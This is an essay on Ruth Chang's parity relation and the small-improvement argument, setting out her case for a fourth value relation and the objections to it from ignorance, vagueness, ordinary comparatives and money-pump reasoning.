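# Ruth Chang's parity and the small-improvement argument: the case and its critics

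## Hard cases and the small-improvement argument

Two things are *on a par* if they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equally good. Ruth Chang proposed parity as a fourth value relation, in addition to better, worse and equally good, which philosophers and decision theorists nearly always assume are the only three. If she is right, the standard theory of rational choice is also incomplete, because it allows a person comparing two options only to prefer one or to be indifferent.

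The argument for parity starts from *hard cases*, in which each option is better in some relevant respects and there is no obvious truth about which is better overall. In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang (2002) asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative, given that each was more creative in some respects. Her other examples compare a career in accounting with one in skydiving, an afternoon at the museum with a hike in the woods, and a duty to keep promises with a duty not to cause unnecessary pain.

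Philosophers have mostly responded in one of three ways. Some, such as Donald Regan, think there is an answer that we do not know: either one of the two artists was more creative, or they were exactly equal. Others, such as Joseph Raz, think Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable, so even an omniscient judge would find no ranking. John Broome has suggested that "more creative" is vague, as "bald" is, and that this is a borderline case, where the term neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. On his view, it is neither true nor false that Mozart was the more creative.

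### What it takes to be comparable

Chang objects that all three camps assume that if two things are comparable, then one is better than the other or they are equally good. She calls this assumption the *Trichotomy Thesis*. It is appealing partly because measurement works this way. Given two sticks, either one is longer or they are the same length, and it is easy to assume that beauty or creativity can be compared in the same way.

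One possible objection to a fourth relation is that "incomparable" simply means "neither better, nor worse, nor equally good", so the Trichotomy Thesis is true by definition and Chang is only using a word differently. Chang replies by imagining a philosopher who recognises only two relations, better and worse, and calls any two equally good things incomparable. Most people would say that this philosopher is mistaken to overlook equality. If this is a mistake, "comparable" has a meaning that does not come from a list of two relations, and it need not come from a list of three either.

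Chang explains what comparability means by separating positive value relations from negative ones. Positive relations, such as "better than" and "at least as good as", describe how two things are related, while negative ones, such as "not worse than" and "neither better than nor equal to", describe only how they are not. Two things are comparable if some positive value relation holds between them, and incomparable if none does. This definition leaves open how many positive relations there are, so people who disagree about the number can still mean the same thing by "comparable". Chang also describes the distinction in terms of differences in value, where equally good things have a difference of zero and incomparable things have no difference at all, not even zero.

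Every comparison also needs a respect in which the items are compared, which Chang calls the *covering consideration*. "Mozart is better than Michelangelo" is incomplete until the speaker specifies a respect, such as creativity, chess or spelling. A covering consideration can include many factors, as goodness as a career includes salary, interesting work, congenial colleagues and time for family life. Chang allows that it may be only a list of such factors, but the list must stay the same throughout an argument.

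### Completeness, transitivity and money pumps

Decision theorists ask the parallel question about preferences, and usually answer it with the axiom of *completeness*, which requires that, of any two options, an agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. An agent has *incomplete preferences* if, for some pair of options, the agent neither prefers one nor is indifferent. *Transitivity* requires an agent who ranks x at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, to rank x at least as high as z.

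Transitivity implies a more specific requirement that matters more here. *PI-transitivity* (for "preferred" and "indifferent") requires that anyone who prefers x to y and is indifferent between y and z also prefers x to z. By transitivity, such a person ranks x at least as high as z. If they also ranked z at least as high as x, they would have to rank y at least as high as x, since they rank y as high as z, and this would contradict their preference for x over y. The parallel requirement for "better" and "equally good" is that whatever is better than one of two equally good things is better than the other.

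The usual defence of such axioms as requirements of rationality is a *money pump*, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves the agent with something worse than it could have kept for free. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a trader can take that person from A to C to B and back to A, charging a small fee for each trade. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, adds that the agent must know the whole series of offers in advance, since losing money to a better-informed trader need not be a sign of irrationality.

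### The argument

Suppose someone must choose between a particular career as a corporate lawyer and a particular career as a philosopher. Fill in the details until it is as plausible as possible that neither is the better career. Now add $1,000 to the lawyer's salary. The small-improvement argument, in Chang's version, then runs:

1. The law career is neither better nor worse than the philosophy career.
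2. The law career plus $1,000 is better than the law career.
3. The law career plus $1,000 is not better than the philosophy career.
4. So the law career is not better than the philosophy career, not worse than it, and not equally good.

Premise 1 already excludes "better" and "worse", so only equality remains to be excluded. Suppose the two original careers were equally good. The law career plus $1,000 is better than the plain law career, by premise 2, so by PI-transitivity it would also be better than the philosophy career. This contradicts premise 3, so the original careers were not equally good.

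The small-improvement argument depends on PI-transitivity, even though it is not listed among the premises. Raleigh shows in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring* that this is true even of formulations that leave transitivity out. Those formulations assume that one of two equally good things can always be substituted for the other in a comparison, and PI-transitivity follows from that assumption. This is a substantive commitment, because some critics would rather give up PI-transitivity than completeness.

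One might also object that the $1,000 may make the law career a better *legal* career without making it a better career, in which case the covering consideration has changed between premises. Chang answers with an example in which both options are legal careers. If neither a career in public interest law nor one in corporate law is the better legal career, and the public interest lawyer's pay rises by $1,000, it still does not seem to follow that public interest law is now the better legal career.

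The argument concludes only that none of the three standard relations holds between the two careers. Philosophers who accept the Trichotomy Thesis infer that the careers are incomparable. Chang does not draw this inference, and offers a separate chaining argument that some such pairs are comparable.

### From Savage to Chang

The idea of testing for indifference with a small bonus is older than the small-improvement argument. The statistician Leonard Savage distrusted introspection, so he wanted to tell indifference from preference by looking at choices. In *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972; first edition 1954), he suggests attaching an arbitrarily small bonus to one of two options. A person who is indifferent between them will presumably choose whichever option carries the bonus. Savage saw that this was not quite a definition, because the tester has to know already what counts as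 a small bonus.

He did not use the test to challenge completeness, which is half of his first postulate. He considered dropping completeness, though, because people feel indecision that they may not want to call indifference. He guessed that this would prove "a blind alley", but added that only an enthusiastic attempt could settle the matter.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, R. Duncan Luce published a version of the argument in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa. In his 1974 version, Ronald de Sousa imagined a woman who seems indifferent between her virtue and $1,000. Like everyone, she prefers $1,500 to $1,000, so by the axioms she ought to prefer $1,500 to her virtue, but she does not. De Sousa said he would rather call the alternatives incomparable than describe her as indifferent throughout.

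In 1986 Raz moved the argument from preferences to judgments of value. His example was a choice between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. He treated insensitivity to small improvements as the mark of incommensurability, by which he meant that none of the three standard relations holds. Gustafsson relies on a similar mark to separate indifference from a gap in someone's preferences. Without such a difference, he argues, replacing every indifference in an agent's preferences with a gap would change nothing practical. Derek Parfit and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong also used the argument in the 1980s. In 2002 Chang gave it its present name and described it as the strongest existing argument for incomparability, but she then used it for a different purpose.

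### The objection from ignorance

Regan, arguing against Raz in 1989, and Christopher Gowans, arguing against Sinnott-Armstrong in 1994, both asked how anyone knows that premises 1 and 3 are true. The options in hard cases are very different from one another, which makes them difficult to weigh. According to Raleigh, Regan holds that a fully rational person would never be justified in judging that neither career is better and that the extra money makes no difference. She should judge only that she is uncertain how they compare. The argument requires the claim "it is not better", which is much stronger than "I cannot see that it is better".

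Chang thinks that no defender of incomparability had answered this objection properly. Her first reply is a case in which ignorance seems out of the question. Someone tastes a cup of sharp, full-bodied coffee and a cup of soothing, fragrant jasmine tea, and judges that neither tastes better to her. She also judges that a slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the original tea, but not better than the coffee. The taster has an authority here that nobody has when comparing careers, because the question is only what tastes better to *her*. A critic who still appeals to ignorance has to say that the taster cannot know, even in principle, which drink she likes more.

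Chang allows that people can misjudge tastes. An extra grain of sugar may make a drink sweeter without anyone noticing, but the difference between coffee and tea is easy to notice. The philosopher Jeff McMahan suggested to her that memory could still mislead, because the taste of the coffee is fading by the time one gets to the tea. He reported having this trouble with whiskies. Chang answers by changing the example to two dresses, one blue and one red, hanging side by side in full view.

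The critic can concede these cases and still resist the argument in all others, since nobody has the same authority over which of two lives would be happier or which of two distributions would be more just. Chang accepts that this position is consistent. But a single pair of drinks for which none of the three relations holds is enough to show that the three don't cover every case.

For cases without such authority, Chang imagines a philosophy department choosing between two candidates, Aye and Bea. To avoid guessing about the future, the committee compares only the philosophical talent shown in the candidates' writings to date. The members read everything, argue about it in detail, collect opinions from around the world and scrutinize the letters of recommendation. They conclude, calmly and carefully, that Aye's work shows neither more nor less talent than Bea's. As Chang describes them,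 they take themselves to have positive evidence that neither candidate is better, and so are not uncertain.

A critic must then say that such committees keep making the same mistake. Chang asks for an explanation of this pattern, which is too regular to come from unrelated errors. Perhaps people conclude that neither option is better because they cannot tell which one is, but Chang's committee did not argue from a lack of evidence.

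I find this reply weaker than the one about coffee and tea.

The committee's verdict supports only premise 1. To support premise 3 as well, the members would have to be just as sure about a slightly improved Aye, with one better paper, and Chang does not say that they are. It is also hard for people making such a comparison to tell whether they have good evidence that neither candidate is better or merely evenly divided evidence.

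Chang adds that judgments like the committee's are very common, and the more common they are, the less plausible it is that all of them are mistaken. Experiments by Messerli and Reuter give this mixed support. In the hard cases they tested, a significant majority of people violated transitivity, and people did not regard the options in some of these cases as incomparable. So ordinary people seem to resist letting a small improvement settle a hard case. But people who violated transitivity had presumably called the two original options equal, which is the verdict Chang wants to exclude.

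### The abstract version

Chang's last reply avoids judgments about particular pairs. She suggests that someone who has never looked at a painting could learn enough about what paintings are to think that some improvements in one painting could not determine whether it was more or less beautiful than another. The general principle is that, for at least some pairs of very different things, adding a dollar, a pleasurable tingle, or some other small good to one cannot change it from worse than the other to better.

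Suppose the law career is worse than the philosophy career at $40,000 a year and better at $400,000, and that the salary rises a dollar at a time. If the law career were either worse or better at every salary, then at some point a one-dollar raise would change it from worse to better, which the principle rules out. So at some salary, say $90,000, the law career is neither worse nor better than the philosophy career.

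If the two careers were equally good at $90,000, the law career at $90,000.50 would be better than the philosophy career, by PI-transitivity, because it is better than the law career at $90,000. By the same reasoning, the law career at $89,999.50 would be worse than the philosophy career. One dollar would then turn the law career from worse to better, which the principle again forbids. So none of the three relations holds at $90,000. The fifty-cent steps matter because the careers could be equal at only one exact salary, so any one-dollar raise that crosses it would take the law career from worse to better.

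Chang allows that some things may be so different that no amount of money would make one better than the other. The argument requires only that there are some pairs for which some amount would. The argument also resembles the old paradox in which removing one grain at a time never destroys a heap, and Chang answers this objection separately.

The critic can still resist the abstract version of the argument, but needs a different reply. Anyone who believes that the careers are always ranked must reject the principle and accept that some particular dollar turns the worse career into the better one, though nobody could say which dollar it is. That sounds incredible, and the critic needs to explain why it does if it is true.

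### Sharp boundaries that nobody can know

Epistemicists about vagueness, such as Timothy Williamson and Roy Sorensen, hold that vague words have sharp boundaries whose location we cannot know. On their view, there is an exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald, but we can't find out what it is. If "better career" is vague in the same way, there may be one exact salary at which the law career equals the philosophy career, with the law career worse at any lower salary and better at any higher one. In that case, premises 1, 2 and 3 are never all true together, and people who accept them have wrongly concluded that there is no ranking, when there is one that nobody can know.

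Sharp boundaries do not guarantee this result, because there could be two, at $80,000 and $100,000, with none of the three relations holding in between. But one more dollar at the upper boundary would still change the law career from "not better" to "better." If we accept that some tiny improvement is decisive, the feeling that none could be is no longer a reason to believe in the gap. The small-improvement argument then has little support for premise 3.

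This meets much of Chang's demand. It gives one cause for the error in every hard case, which explains the regularity, and it explains why the committee would learn nothing by reading Aye and Bea again. It also applies to the coffee and tea, because "tastes better to me" is vague too. Chang thought it absurd that someone could be unable in principle to know which drink tastes better to her, but a person's authority over her own tastes need not extend to the exact position of a boundary.

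The epistemicist explanation accounts only for why people do not know the answer, whereas Chang's committee judges that neither option is better. To account for that judgment, the epistemicist has to add that people slide from not being able to tell which is better to judging that neither is, which is close to the mistake Chang had already considered and rejected. How serious this problem is depends on whether the committee has the positive evidence that Chang credits it with. The explanation also holds only if epistemicism is the right theory of vagueness, which many philosophers doubt, and if hard cases are borderline cases, which Chang denies.

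## The step to a fourth relation and the objection from vagueness

The small-improvement argument leaves open whether Mozart and Michelangelo are on a par or incomparable. Chang therefore needs two further arguments, one that some such pairs are comparable and another that they are not merely borderline cases of "better".

### The chaining argument

Imagine a sculptor exactly like Michelangelo but slightly less creative in one respect, then another slightly worse than the first, and so on down to Talentlessi, a very bad sculptor. Mozart and Talentlessi are certainly comparable, because Mozart is clearly more creative.

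Chang then works back up the chain. Her key premise, the *Small Unidimensional Difference Principle*, is that if two very different things are comparable, a small change to one of them in a single respect cannot make them incomparable. So if Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, he is also comparable with the slightly better sculptor one step up, then with the next, and eventually with Michelangelo. Since none of the three standard relations holds between Mozart and Michelangelo, there must be a fourth relation.

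The argument assumes that there is a chain in which each step changes one respect and nothing else. A chain can fail to do this. If a lawyer's salary rises from $82,000 to $515,600, for example, at some point the lawyer becomes rich, which may itself matter to the comparison. Chang needs only one chain that works, and she suggests repairing faulty ones by giving the earlier careers a smaller amount of the new value, or by improving one option while worsening the other. The argument does not assume that comparability is transitive. If it did, the chain would be unnecessary, because Mozart and Michelangelo are each comparable with Talentlessi.

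Chang also limits the principle. Suppose that nobody can weigh one person's well-being against another's, as many economists have believed since the 1930s. We can still rank some outcomes by the Pareto rule, on which one outcome is better than another if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. Let (10, 9) be an outcome in which you have a well-being of 10 and I have 9. The outcomes (10, 9) and (9, 10) are incomparable by this rule. But raising your well-being in the second outcome from 9 to 10 gives (10, 10), which is better than (10, 9). A small change in one respect has made incomparable outcomes comparable, and undoing it would make them incomparable again. Chang concludes that the principle applies only where the relevant respects can be balanced against each other, and that we have to check whether this is so in each hard case.

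This restriction may not be enough. Suppose that a unit of achievement in sculpture may reasonably count for anything from half to twice as much as a unit in music, and that one artist is more creative than another only if he scores higher on every reasonable weighting. Give Mozart 100 units in music. A sculptor with 49 units is less creative than Mozart, because he scores only 98 even on the weighting most favorable to him. A sculptor with 51 units scores 102 on that weighting but 25.5 on the least favorable one, so neither artist is ahead on every weighting. Music and sculpture trade off here, within limits, yet adding two units ends comparability. Chang could classify this as another special rule, like the Pareto rule, but an incomparabilist may think that it describes quite well how people judge creativity, and it is up to Chang to show that it does not.

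### Is "comparable" vague?

A *sorites* argument starts from a case where a vague word clearly applies and repeats a step that seems too small to matter until it reaches a case where the word clearly does not. For example, someone with £1 is not rich, and one more pound never makes a person rich, so someone with a million pounds is not rich.

Chang acknowledges that the chaining argument has this form, but she points out that some arguments of the same form are sound. For example, zero is a natural number, and adding one to a natural number always gives another, so every number in the series is natural. This argument works because "natural number" is precise. Chang suggests that "comparable" may be precise too, since two things either are comparable or are not, and one pair never seems *more* comparable than another. She does not regard this as decisive.

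Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that the chaining argument fails whether "comparable" is vague or precise. If it is vague, Talentlessi may be clearly comparable with Mozart, Michelangelo clearly incomparable with him, and some sculptors in between borderline cases. No single step would seem to make the difference, just as no single pound seems to make someone rich, so Chang's principle would seem true even if it were false. If "comparable" is precise, incomparabilists must believe that comparability ends at some exact step. Chang's principle denies this, so anyone who accepts the principle has already rejected the incomparabilists' view without needing the chain.

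The second half of this dilemma is less damaging than the first. A sharp cutoff between comparable and incomparable sculptors is hard to believe, and Chang can use that against incomparabilism with or without setting out a chain. But if the cutoff is vague, her principle loses its main support.

Chang, in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?* (2022), replies that "comparable" could hardly be vague unless "better", "worse" or "equally good" were vague too. Elson can accept this. On the view he describes, the sculptors near the cutoff are borderline cases of "less creative than Mozart". Michelangelo is further up the chain, where all three relations clearly fail, so showing that Michelangelo is not a borderline case does not answer Elson.

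Elson claims that an argument with the form of a sorites is suspect until its defender shows otherwise, and Chang has not done so. He does not claim to have proved that the chaining argument is a fallacy. We know that the argument about wealth has gone wrong because we know that millionaires are rich, but we cannot simply assume that Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable.

Henrik Andersson argues in *Parity and Comparability* (2016) that the principle may beg the question, and that it leaves very little room for incomparability. If small differences in single respects can add up to any difference at all, a chain of them can connect almost anything to something clearly comparable. Chang answers that she restricted the principle to certain cases, and that the case of Mozart and Michelangelo seems to her to be one of them. She has no further argument for readers who do not share this impression.

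### Are hard cases borderline cases?

A more general objection is that Mozart and Michelangelo are themselves a borderline case of "more creative". *Supervaluationism*, a common account of vagueness, holds that a vague word can be made precise in several acceptable ways, called sharpenings. A sentence is definitely true if it is true on every sharpening, definitely false if false on every sharpening, and otherwise borderline. On this view, each weighting is a sharpening of "more creative", and the sculptor with 51 units is more creative than Mozart on some sharpenings but not on others. He is therefore a borderline case, rather than incomparable with Mozart.

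The same could be true of the careers in the small-improvement argument. On some sharpenings of "better career" the law career is better, and on others the philosophy career is. Another $1,000 for the lawyer changes the result on only a few sharpenings. So it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that the improved law career is better than the philosophy career, but the small-improvement argument works only if this is false.

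Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, objects that the argument fails to distinguish incomparability from indeterminacy. Gustafsson agrees that the argument fails because some of its comparisons might be indeterminate, but rejects Espinoza's case for this conclusion. He also defends the appeal to indeterminacy against two replies that Chang made in 2002.

Chang's first reply is that the two kinds of case *seem* different. If Herbert is borderline bald, then insofar as we are willing to call him bald, we are also willing to call him not bald. But the committee comparing Aye and Bea is inclined to judge that Aye is not more talented, without also being inclined to judge that she is.

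Ryan Wasserman objects that this difference may arise because "bald" describes one person, while "more talented" compares two. A fairer test would use "balder". Gustafsson, making a different point, imagines one man with less hair, spread evenly over his scalp, and another with more hair but some sparse patches. If it is indeterminate how much each factor counts, it may be indeterminate which man is balder. Many people would probably say that neither is, much as the committee does about Aye and Bea. Chang says she sees no such difference between words that describe one thing and words that compare two, but the example suggests that her first reply is weak.

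Her second reply is better. Jack has to sort items into two piles, according to whether a given word applies to them. He knows all the relevant facts, and nothing depends on the result. When he gets to Herbert, a borderline case, he may as well flip a coin. If Jill puts Herbert in the other pile, she and Jack have no real disagreement. But if Jack decides that Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo and Jill decides that he was not, they do disagree, and they can give arguments. A coin flip would leave something unresolved, which Chang calls a *resolutional remainder*.

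One might answer that Jack and Jill are only choosing different weightings, each an acceptable sharpening. Chang replies that the choice of weighting is a matter for argument, as when philosophers disagree about whether originality matters more than clarity. She accepts that stipulation can settle some questions about creativity, perhaps including whether fame during an artist's lifetime counts towards it.

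Other defenders of vagueness accept that something is left over and try to explain it differently. Robert Williams points to the anxiety people feel when a lot is at stake, and to their awareness that equally sensible people might stipulate differently. Chang responds with the example of a teacher comparing two very different finger paintings, by Timmy and Tommy. Little is at stake, but the teacher still does not settle which painting is more beautiful by picking one arbitrarily. Perhaps evaluative words are vague in a special way that stipulation cannot resolve, but the defender of vagueness then has to explain what this special vagueness is and why it counts as vagueness.

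Even if the coin-flip test succeeds, it counts against vagueness but not against ignorance, which Chang has to exclude separately to establish parity. If Mozart was in fact more creative and nobody knows it, flipping a coin would leave the question open in just the same way.

### Broome's collapsing principle

Broome tried to show that vagueness is the *only* possible explanation of hard cases. His argument depends on the *collapsing principle*, which can be stated for any comparative "more F":

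> If it is definitely false that x is more F than y, and not definitely false that y is more F than x, then it is definitely true that y is more F than x.

The thought behind the principle is that y has a better claim than x to be more F, which should be enough to make y more F than x.

Suppose some sculptors in the chain are definitely neither more creative than Mozart, nor less creative, nor equally creative. Below them are sculptors who are definitely less creative than Mozart. Unless the boundary between these groups is sharp, some sculptor is a borderline case of "less creative than Mozart". This sculptor is definitely not more creative than Mozart, but it is not definitely false that Mozart is more creative than him. By the collapsing principle, Mozart is then definitely more creative, so the sculptor is not a borderline case. Therefore, if "less creative than Mozart" has any borderline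 cases, no sculptor can be in the first group, which would rule out both parity and incomparability.

In Gustafsson's counterexample, baldness makes a cavalier worse, and two cavaliers are alike in every other respect that matters to being a good cavalier. The first is definitely not bald, and the second is borderline bald. It is therefore definitely false that the second is better than the first, but not definitely false that the first is better than the second. By the collapsing principle, the first is definitely better. But he is better only if the second is bald, which is indeterminate.

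Broome now accepts that the principle has exceptions. In his chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's *Value Incommensurability* (2022), he credits Elson with a counterexample. When Elson plans a holiday, he prefers any large country to any country that is not large, and size makes no other difference to him. China is definitely large, Ireland is definitely not, and France is borderline. The collapsing principle implies that France is definitely better than Ireland, which requires France to be definitely large, and that China is definitely better than France, which requires France to be definitely *not* large. Broome thinks that such examples are contrived and that the principle may still hold in ordinary cases. But a principle with known exceptions cannot prove that parity is impossible, so Broome has to show that hard cases are not among them.

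### Broome and Chang in 2022

In the same chapter, Broome offers another argument for vagueness, based on Sartre's example of a student who must choose between staying with his mother and leaving to join the Free French in Britain. In Broome's version, the student decides to stay and turns down a fairly safe passage to Britain. The next day only a more dangerous passage is available, and he takes it. He ends up with an outcome definitely worse than one he could have had, although neither choice seemed wrong.

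If "better" is vague, Broome can explain how the student went wrong. The safe passage is better than the dangerous one, so on every sharpening either the safe passage was better than staying or staying was better than the dangerous passage. The student therefore definitely made one wrong choice, though there may be no answer as to which. If staying definitely stands in none of the three relations to either passage, both choices were permissible, and Broome finds no satisfactory explanation of how the student went wrong.

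Chang, whose paper is the next chapter in the volume, thinks there need not be anything to explain. Her example is someone who chooses interior design over investment banking and then gives up design for the same banking job without its year-end bonus. She calls this *normative leakage* and considers it permissible. She argues that hard choices let people change the direction of their lives, and that doing so sometimes involves a loss. They can also commit themselves to one option, which gives them a new reason to choose it and may rule out switching later.

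Neither argument is likely to persuade the other side. Broome's is convincing only if the student must have made a mistake, and Chang's only if he need not have made one. But Chang has less to prove in one respect, because she needs only one hard case that vagueness does not explain, whereas Broome wants vagueness to explain them all. She objects that Broome must then be able to arrange the options in every hard case on a scale from worse to better.

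### An argument from ordinary comparisons

Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, argue that parity conflicts with the logic of words like "more" and "as". If Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, it seems to follow that Kyle's is better. But if the two papers were on a par, Taylor's would not be as good as Kyle's, and Kyle's would not be better. The inference seems just as valid with "beautiful", "interesting" or an invented adjective. They argue that the best explanation is Comparability, the principle that of any two things that can be assessed for how F they are, one is at least as F as the other. Chang denies this, so in their terminology she believes in incomparability.

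An opponent might reply that people who say "not as good as" already assume that the two things are comparable. Dorr and colleagues answer that we can say "Taylor's paper might be as good as Kyle's" without assuming this. In any case, the reply would not help Chang, because things on a par are comparable in her sense. She would have to say instead that speakers assume the Trichotomy Thesis.

Chang believes that people assume it without thinking, so she could say that the inference seems valid only because of this assumption. Dorr and colleagues reply that such a deep habit of inference helps determine what the words mean. They also note that people do not usually mistake a rule for a valid one just because it holds in most cases. Most food is not pecan pie, but nobody thinks that "this is food, so it is not a pecan pie" is valid. Chang therefore has to explain how "better" and "as good as"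 came to leave room for a fourth relation that speakers ignore when they reason. Dorr and colleagues have to explain why so many philosophers think they have found exceptions, and they suggest that these philosophers have mistaken borderline cases for something else.

They also argue from *Strong Monotonicity*, the principle that if x is good and y is not, x is better than y. Suppose that the law career with an extra $1,000 is just good enough to count as good, that the original law career is not, and that the philosophy career stands in none of the three relations to either. If the philosophy career is good, it is better than the original law career. If it is not good, the improved law career is better than it. Either result contradicts the supposition, so the line between good careers and others could never fall between the two law careers. *In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg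 and Carlson 2024) responds to the arguments that use Strong Monotonicity, but the inference from "not as good" to "better" does not depend on that principle.

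## Whether the premises can be accepted together

The appeals to ignorance and vagueness challenge particular premises of the small-improvement argument. In *Conflicting Reasons in the Small-Improvement Argument* (2010), Johan Gustafsson and Nicolas Espinoza object instead that there may be a reason to believe each premise but no reason to believe all of them together. The objection also appears in two theses, Espinoza's *Comparing values* and Gustafsson's *Essays on value, preference and freedom*.

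### The argument about preferences

Their target is a version of the argument about what a rational person may prefer. Take someone who

- prefers neither the law career nor the philosophy career to the other,
- prefers the law career plus $1,000 to the plain law career, and
- does not prefer the law career plus $1,000 to the philosophy career.

The argument's two main premises are that a rational person may have these preferences (the *hard-case preferences*) and that rationality requires PI-transitivity. By the same steps as in Chang's version, such a person is not indifferent between the original careers either, so rationality does not require completeness.

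This conclusion follows as long as a rational person may have all the hard-case preferences at once. It is not enough that she may have each of them separately. A voter, for example, may vote for either of two candidates but not for both.

Whether anyone has such preferences also depends on what a preference is. Raleigh points out that economists often identify preferences with actual choices. Someone who has to choose between two careers will choose one, so that definition leaves little room for a gap in their preferences. The argument is more plausible if a preference is a state of mind that can cause and explain a choice, because people can then choose without having a preference.

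### Substituting equals for equals

Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, replaces the coffee and tea with a lemon sorbet and an apple pie. The taster judges that neither tastes better to her, even after whipped cream improves the pie. Chang then uses substitution to rule out equality. If the plain pie and the sorbet were equally tasty, we could replace "plain pie" with "sorbet" in "the pie with cream tastes better than the plain pie". It would follow that the pie with cream tastes better than the sorbet, which the taster denies.

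The argument still depends on PI-transitivity, which the substitution rule implies. Chang thinks more specific principles of this kind are plausible only because the substitution rule is.

In *Hard cases of comparison*, Messerli and Reuter (2016) present a similar version that they say does not involve transitivity, and they later added that it needs only first-order logic. Logic allows substitution when "x = y" means that x and y are the same thing. Two equally good careers are not the same thing, so, as Raleigh objects, substituting one for the other needs a further assumption about value.

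### How reasons can conflict

Suppose Ann tells you that it is raining in Paris and that Bob always lies, while Bob tells you that it is raining in Rome and that Ann always lies. You have some reason to believe each report about the weather, and both could be true. But if you trust Ann you have no reason to believe Bob, and if you trust Bob you have no reason to believe Ann, so you have no reason to believe that it is raining in both cities. Gustafsson and Espinoza think that we similarly have some reason to accept each premise of the small-improvement argument, but no reason to accept them together. If they are right, the argument fails even if neither premise is false.

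Money pumps show how this can happen. Suppose someone prefers the improved law career to the plain one and is indifferent between the philosophy career and each of them. She starts with the improved law career. Since she is indifferent, she may accept a trader's offer to swap it for the philosophy career, and then another to swap that for the plain law career. If she accepts both, she loses $1,000 that she could have kept, which is a reason to think that violating PI-transitivity is irrational.

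Now suppose she has preference gaps instead of indifference. She still prefers neither option in either swap, so it seems that she may accept both, which would lose her the same $1,000. If this loss counts against the indifferent person, it seems to count against the person with gaps as well. Both have the hard-case preferences, so the reason for PI-transitivity is also a reason to think those preferences are irrational.

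The two cases are hard to separate by asking whether the pump *forces* the agent to lose money or only permits it. Raleigh credits Gustafsson with observing that money pumps against incomplete preferences show at best that the agent may accept the losing trades, whereas money pumps against intransitive preferences are supposed to show that she must. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A must accept them, because she prefers what she gets at every step. But in the pump against PI-transitivity above, the agent is indifferent between the options in each swap, so she could refuse both swaps. The trader could offer a small bonus for each swap, but that may not move her, since an extra $1,000 does not move her from philosophy to law.

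This money pump supports PI-transitivity only if we count pumps that merely permit a loss, and in that case it is also an argument against the hard-case preferences. Raleigh adds that money-pump arguments for transitivity assume completeness, so someone arguing against completeness can't use them.

In *The Small-Improvement Argument Rescued*, Carlson (2011) replies to Gustafsson and Espinoza that modifying one of the two main premises avoids the conflict. Any modified version of the argument must still imply a gap somewhere in the person's preferences, or it no longer counts against completeness.

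Both premises can also be supported without money pumps. Suppose that reasonable weightings determine which career is better, as they did for Mozart and the sculptors, and that two careers are equally good only if they score the same on every weighting. PI-transitivity then holds, because anything that scores higher than one of two equally good careers on every weighting also scores higher than the other. The judgments in the small-improvement argument can also be true, since $1,000 raises the law career's score on every weighting without lifting it above the philosophy career on all of them. Anyone with a good reason to accept this view of value has a reason to accept the premises together. But defenders of vagueness interpret the weightings differently, and a person whose preferences follow this pattern can still lose $1,000 to the trader.

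### Running the argument backwards

Raleigh objects that the small-improvement argument can just as easily refute PI-transitivity. This version keeps the same hard-case preferences but assumes completeness. The person prefers neither of the original careers to the other, so by completeness she is indifferent between them. She prefers the improved law career to the plain one but not to the philosophy career, so PI-transitivity is false.

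On Raleigh's view, the argument establishes only that three claims cannot all be true: a rational person may have the hard-case preferences, rationality requires PI-transitivity, and rationality requires completeness. Each side rejects a different claim.

| Who | Gives up | Attitude to the two original careers |
|---|---|---|
| Chang and Raz | Completeness | Neither a preference nor indifference |
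| Defenders of intransitive preferences | PI-transitivity | Indifference |
| Regan and Gowans | The rationality of the hard-case preferences | Uncertainty about how they compare |

Gustafsson now thinks that there are compelling money pumps for both completeness and transitivity, which would put him in the last group.

Raleigh calls the argument a red herring because the choice between completeness and transitivity has to be made on other grounds. Philosophers dispute those grounds. Arif Ahmed, for example, argues that an agent with cyclic preferences can escape the known money pumps by foreseeing them and refusing to trade. Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer is a direct counterexample to transitivity. A person wears a device that delivers an electric current. Each turn of the dial raises the current imperceptibly and pays $10,000, so every turn seems worth taking, but at the end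 the person would give back all the money to be free of the pain. Larry Temkin argues that the value of an option may depend on what we are comparing it with, in which case "better" need not be transitive either.

Every valid argument can be reversed in this way, so this is a serious problem only for someone who finds completeness at least as plausible as PI-transitivity. Many people find completeness less plausible. The game theorist Robert Aumann called it "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms of utility theory, and Raleigh is weakly inclined to think that transitivity is more central to rational choice. But he is right that the small-improvement argument does not support ranking transitivity above completeness.

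Someone who gives up PI-transitivity still has to explain why small improvements settle some choices and not others. If two law firms are equally appealing, an extra $1,000 from one of them settles the choice, but the same $1,000 does not settle the choice between law and philosophy. Someone who calls both pairs "equally good" is using one term for two cases in which the same improvement has different effects. Chang could reply that the first pair is equally good and the second is on a par.

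### How people judge hard cases

Messerli and Reuter tested whether people actually make this distinction by comparing participants' patterns of response to descriptions of easy and hard choices. Two extra holidays should make one option better in an easy choice, such as between two equally appealing law firms, but not in a hard one, such as between careers as a lawyer and an artist. They found very little support for Regan's view, which leaves no room for this difference because it holds that one option is always better unless the two are exactly equal.

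In the hard cases, most participants violated *negative transitivity*, not PI-transitivity. Negative transitivity is the requirement that if x is not better than y, and y is not better than z, then x is not better than z. A participant violates it by thinking that law with extra holidays is not better than art, that art is not better than plain law, and that law with extra holidays is better than plain law. Everyone who makes the hard-case judgments violates negative transitivity, including people who think that law and art stand in none of the three standard relations, so the violations do not imply that participants considered law and art equally good.

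The result is therefore evidence that most people make the judgments on which the small-improvement argument depends, and Chang cites it as such in *Hard Choices*. It does not show whether they would rather give up completeness or PI-transitivity. Regan could accept the result entirely, because he is talking about what a fully rational person would judge. A more informative experiment would explain the inconsistency to participants and ask which claim they wanted to withdraw. If most people kept their hard-case judgments after thinking about the inconsistency, those judgments would be harder to dismiss as careless.

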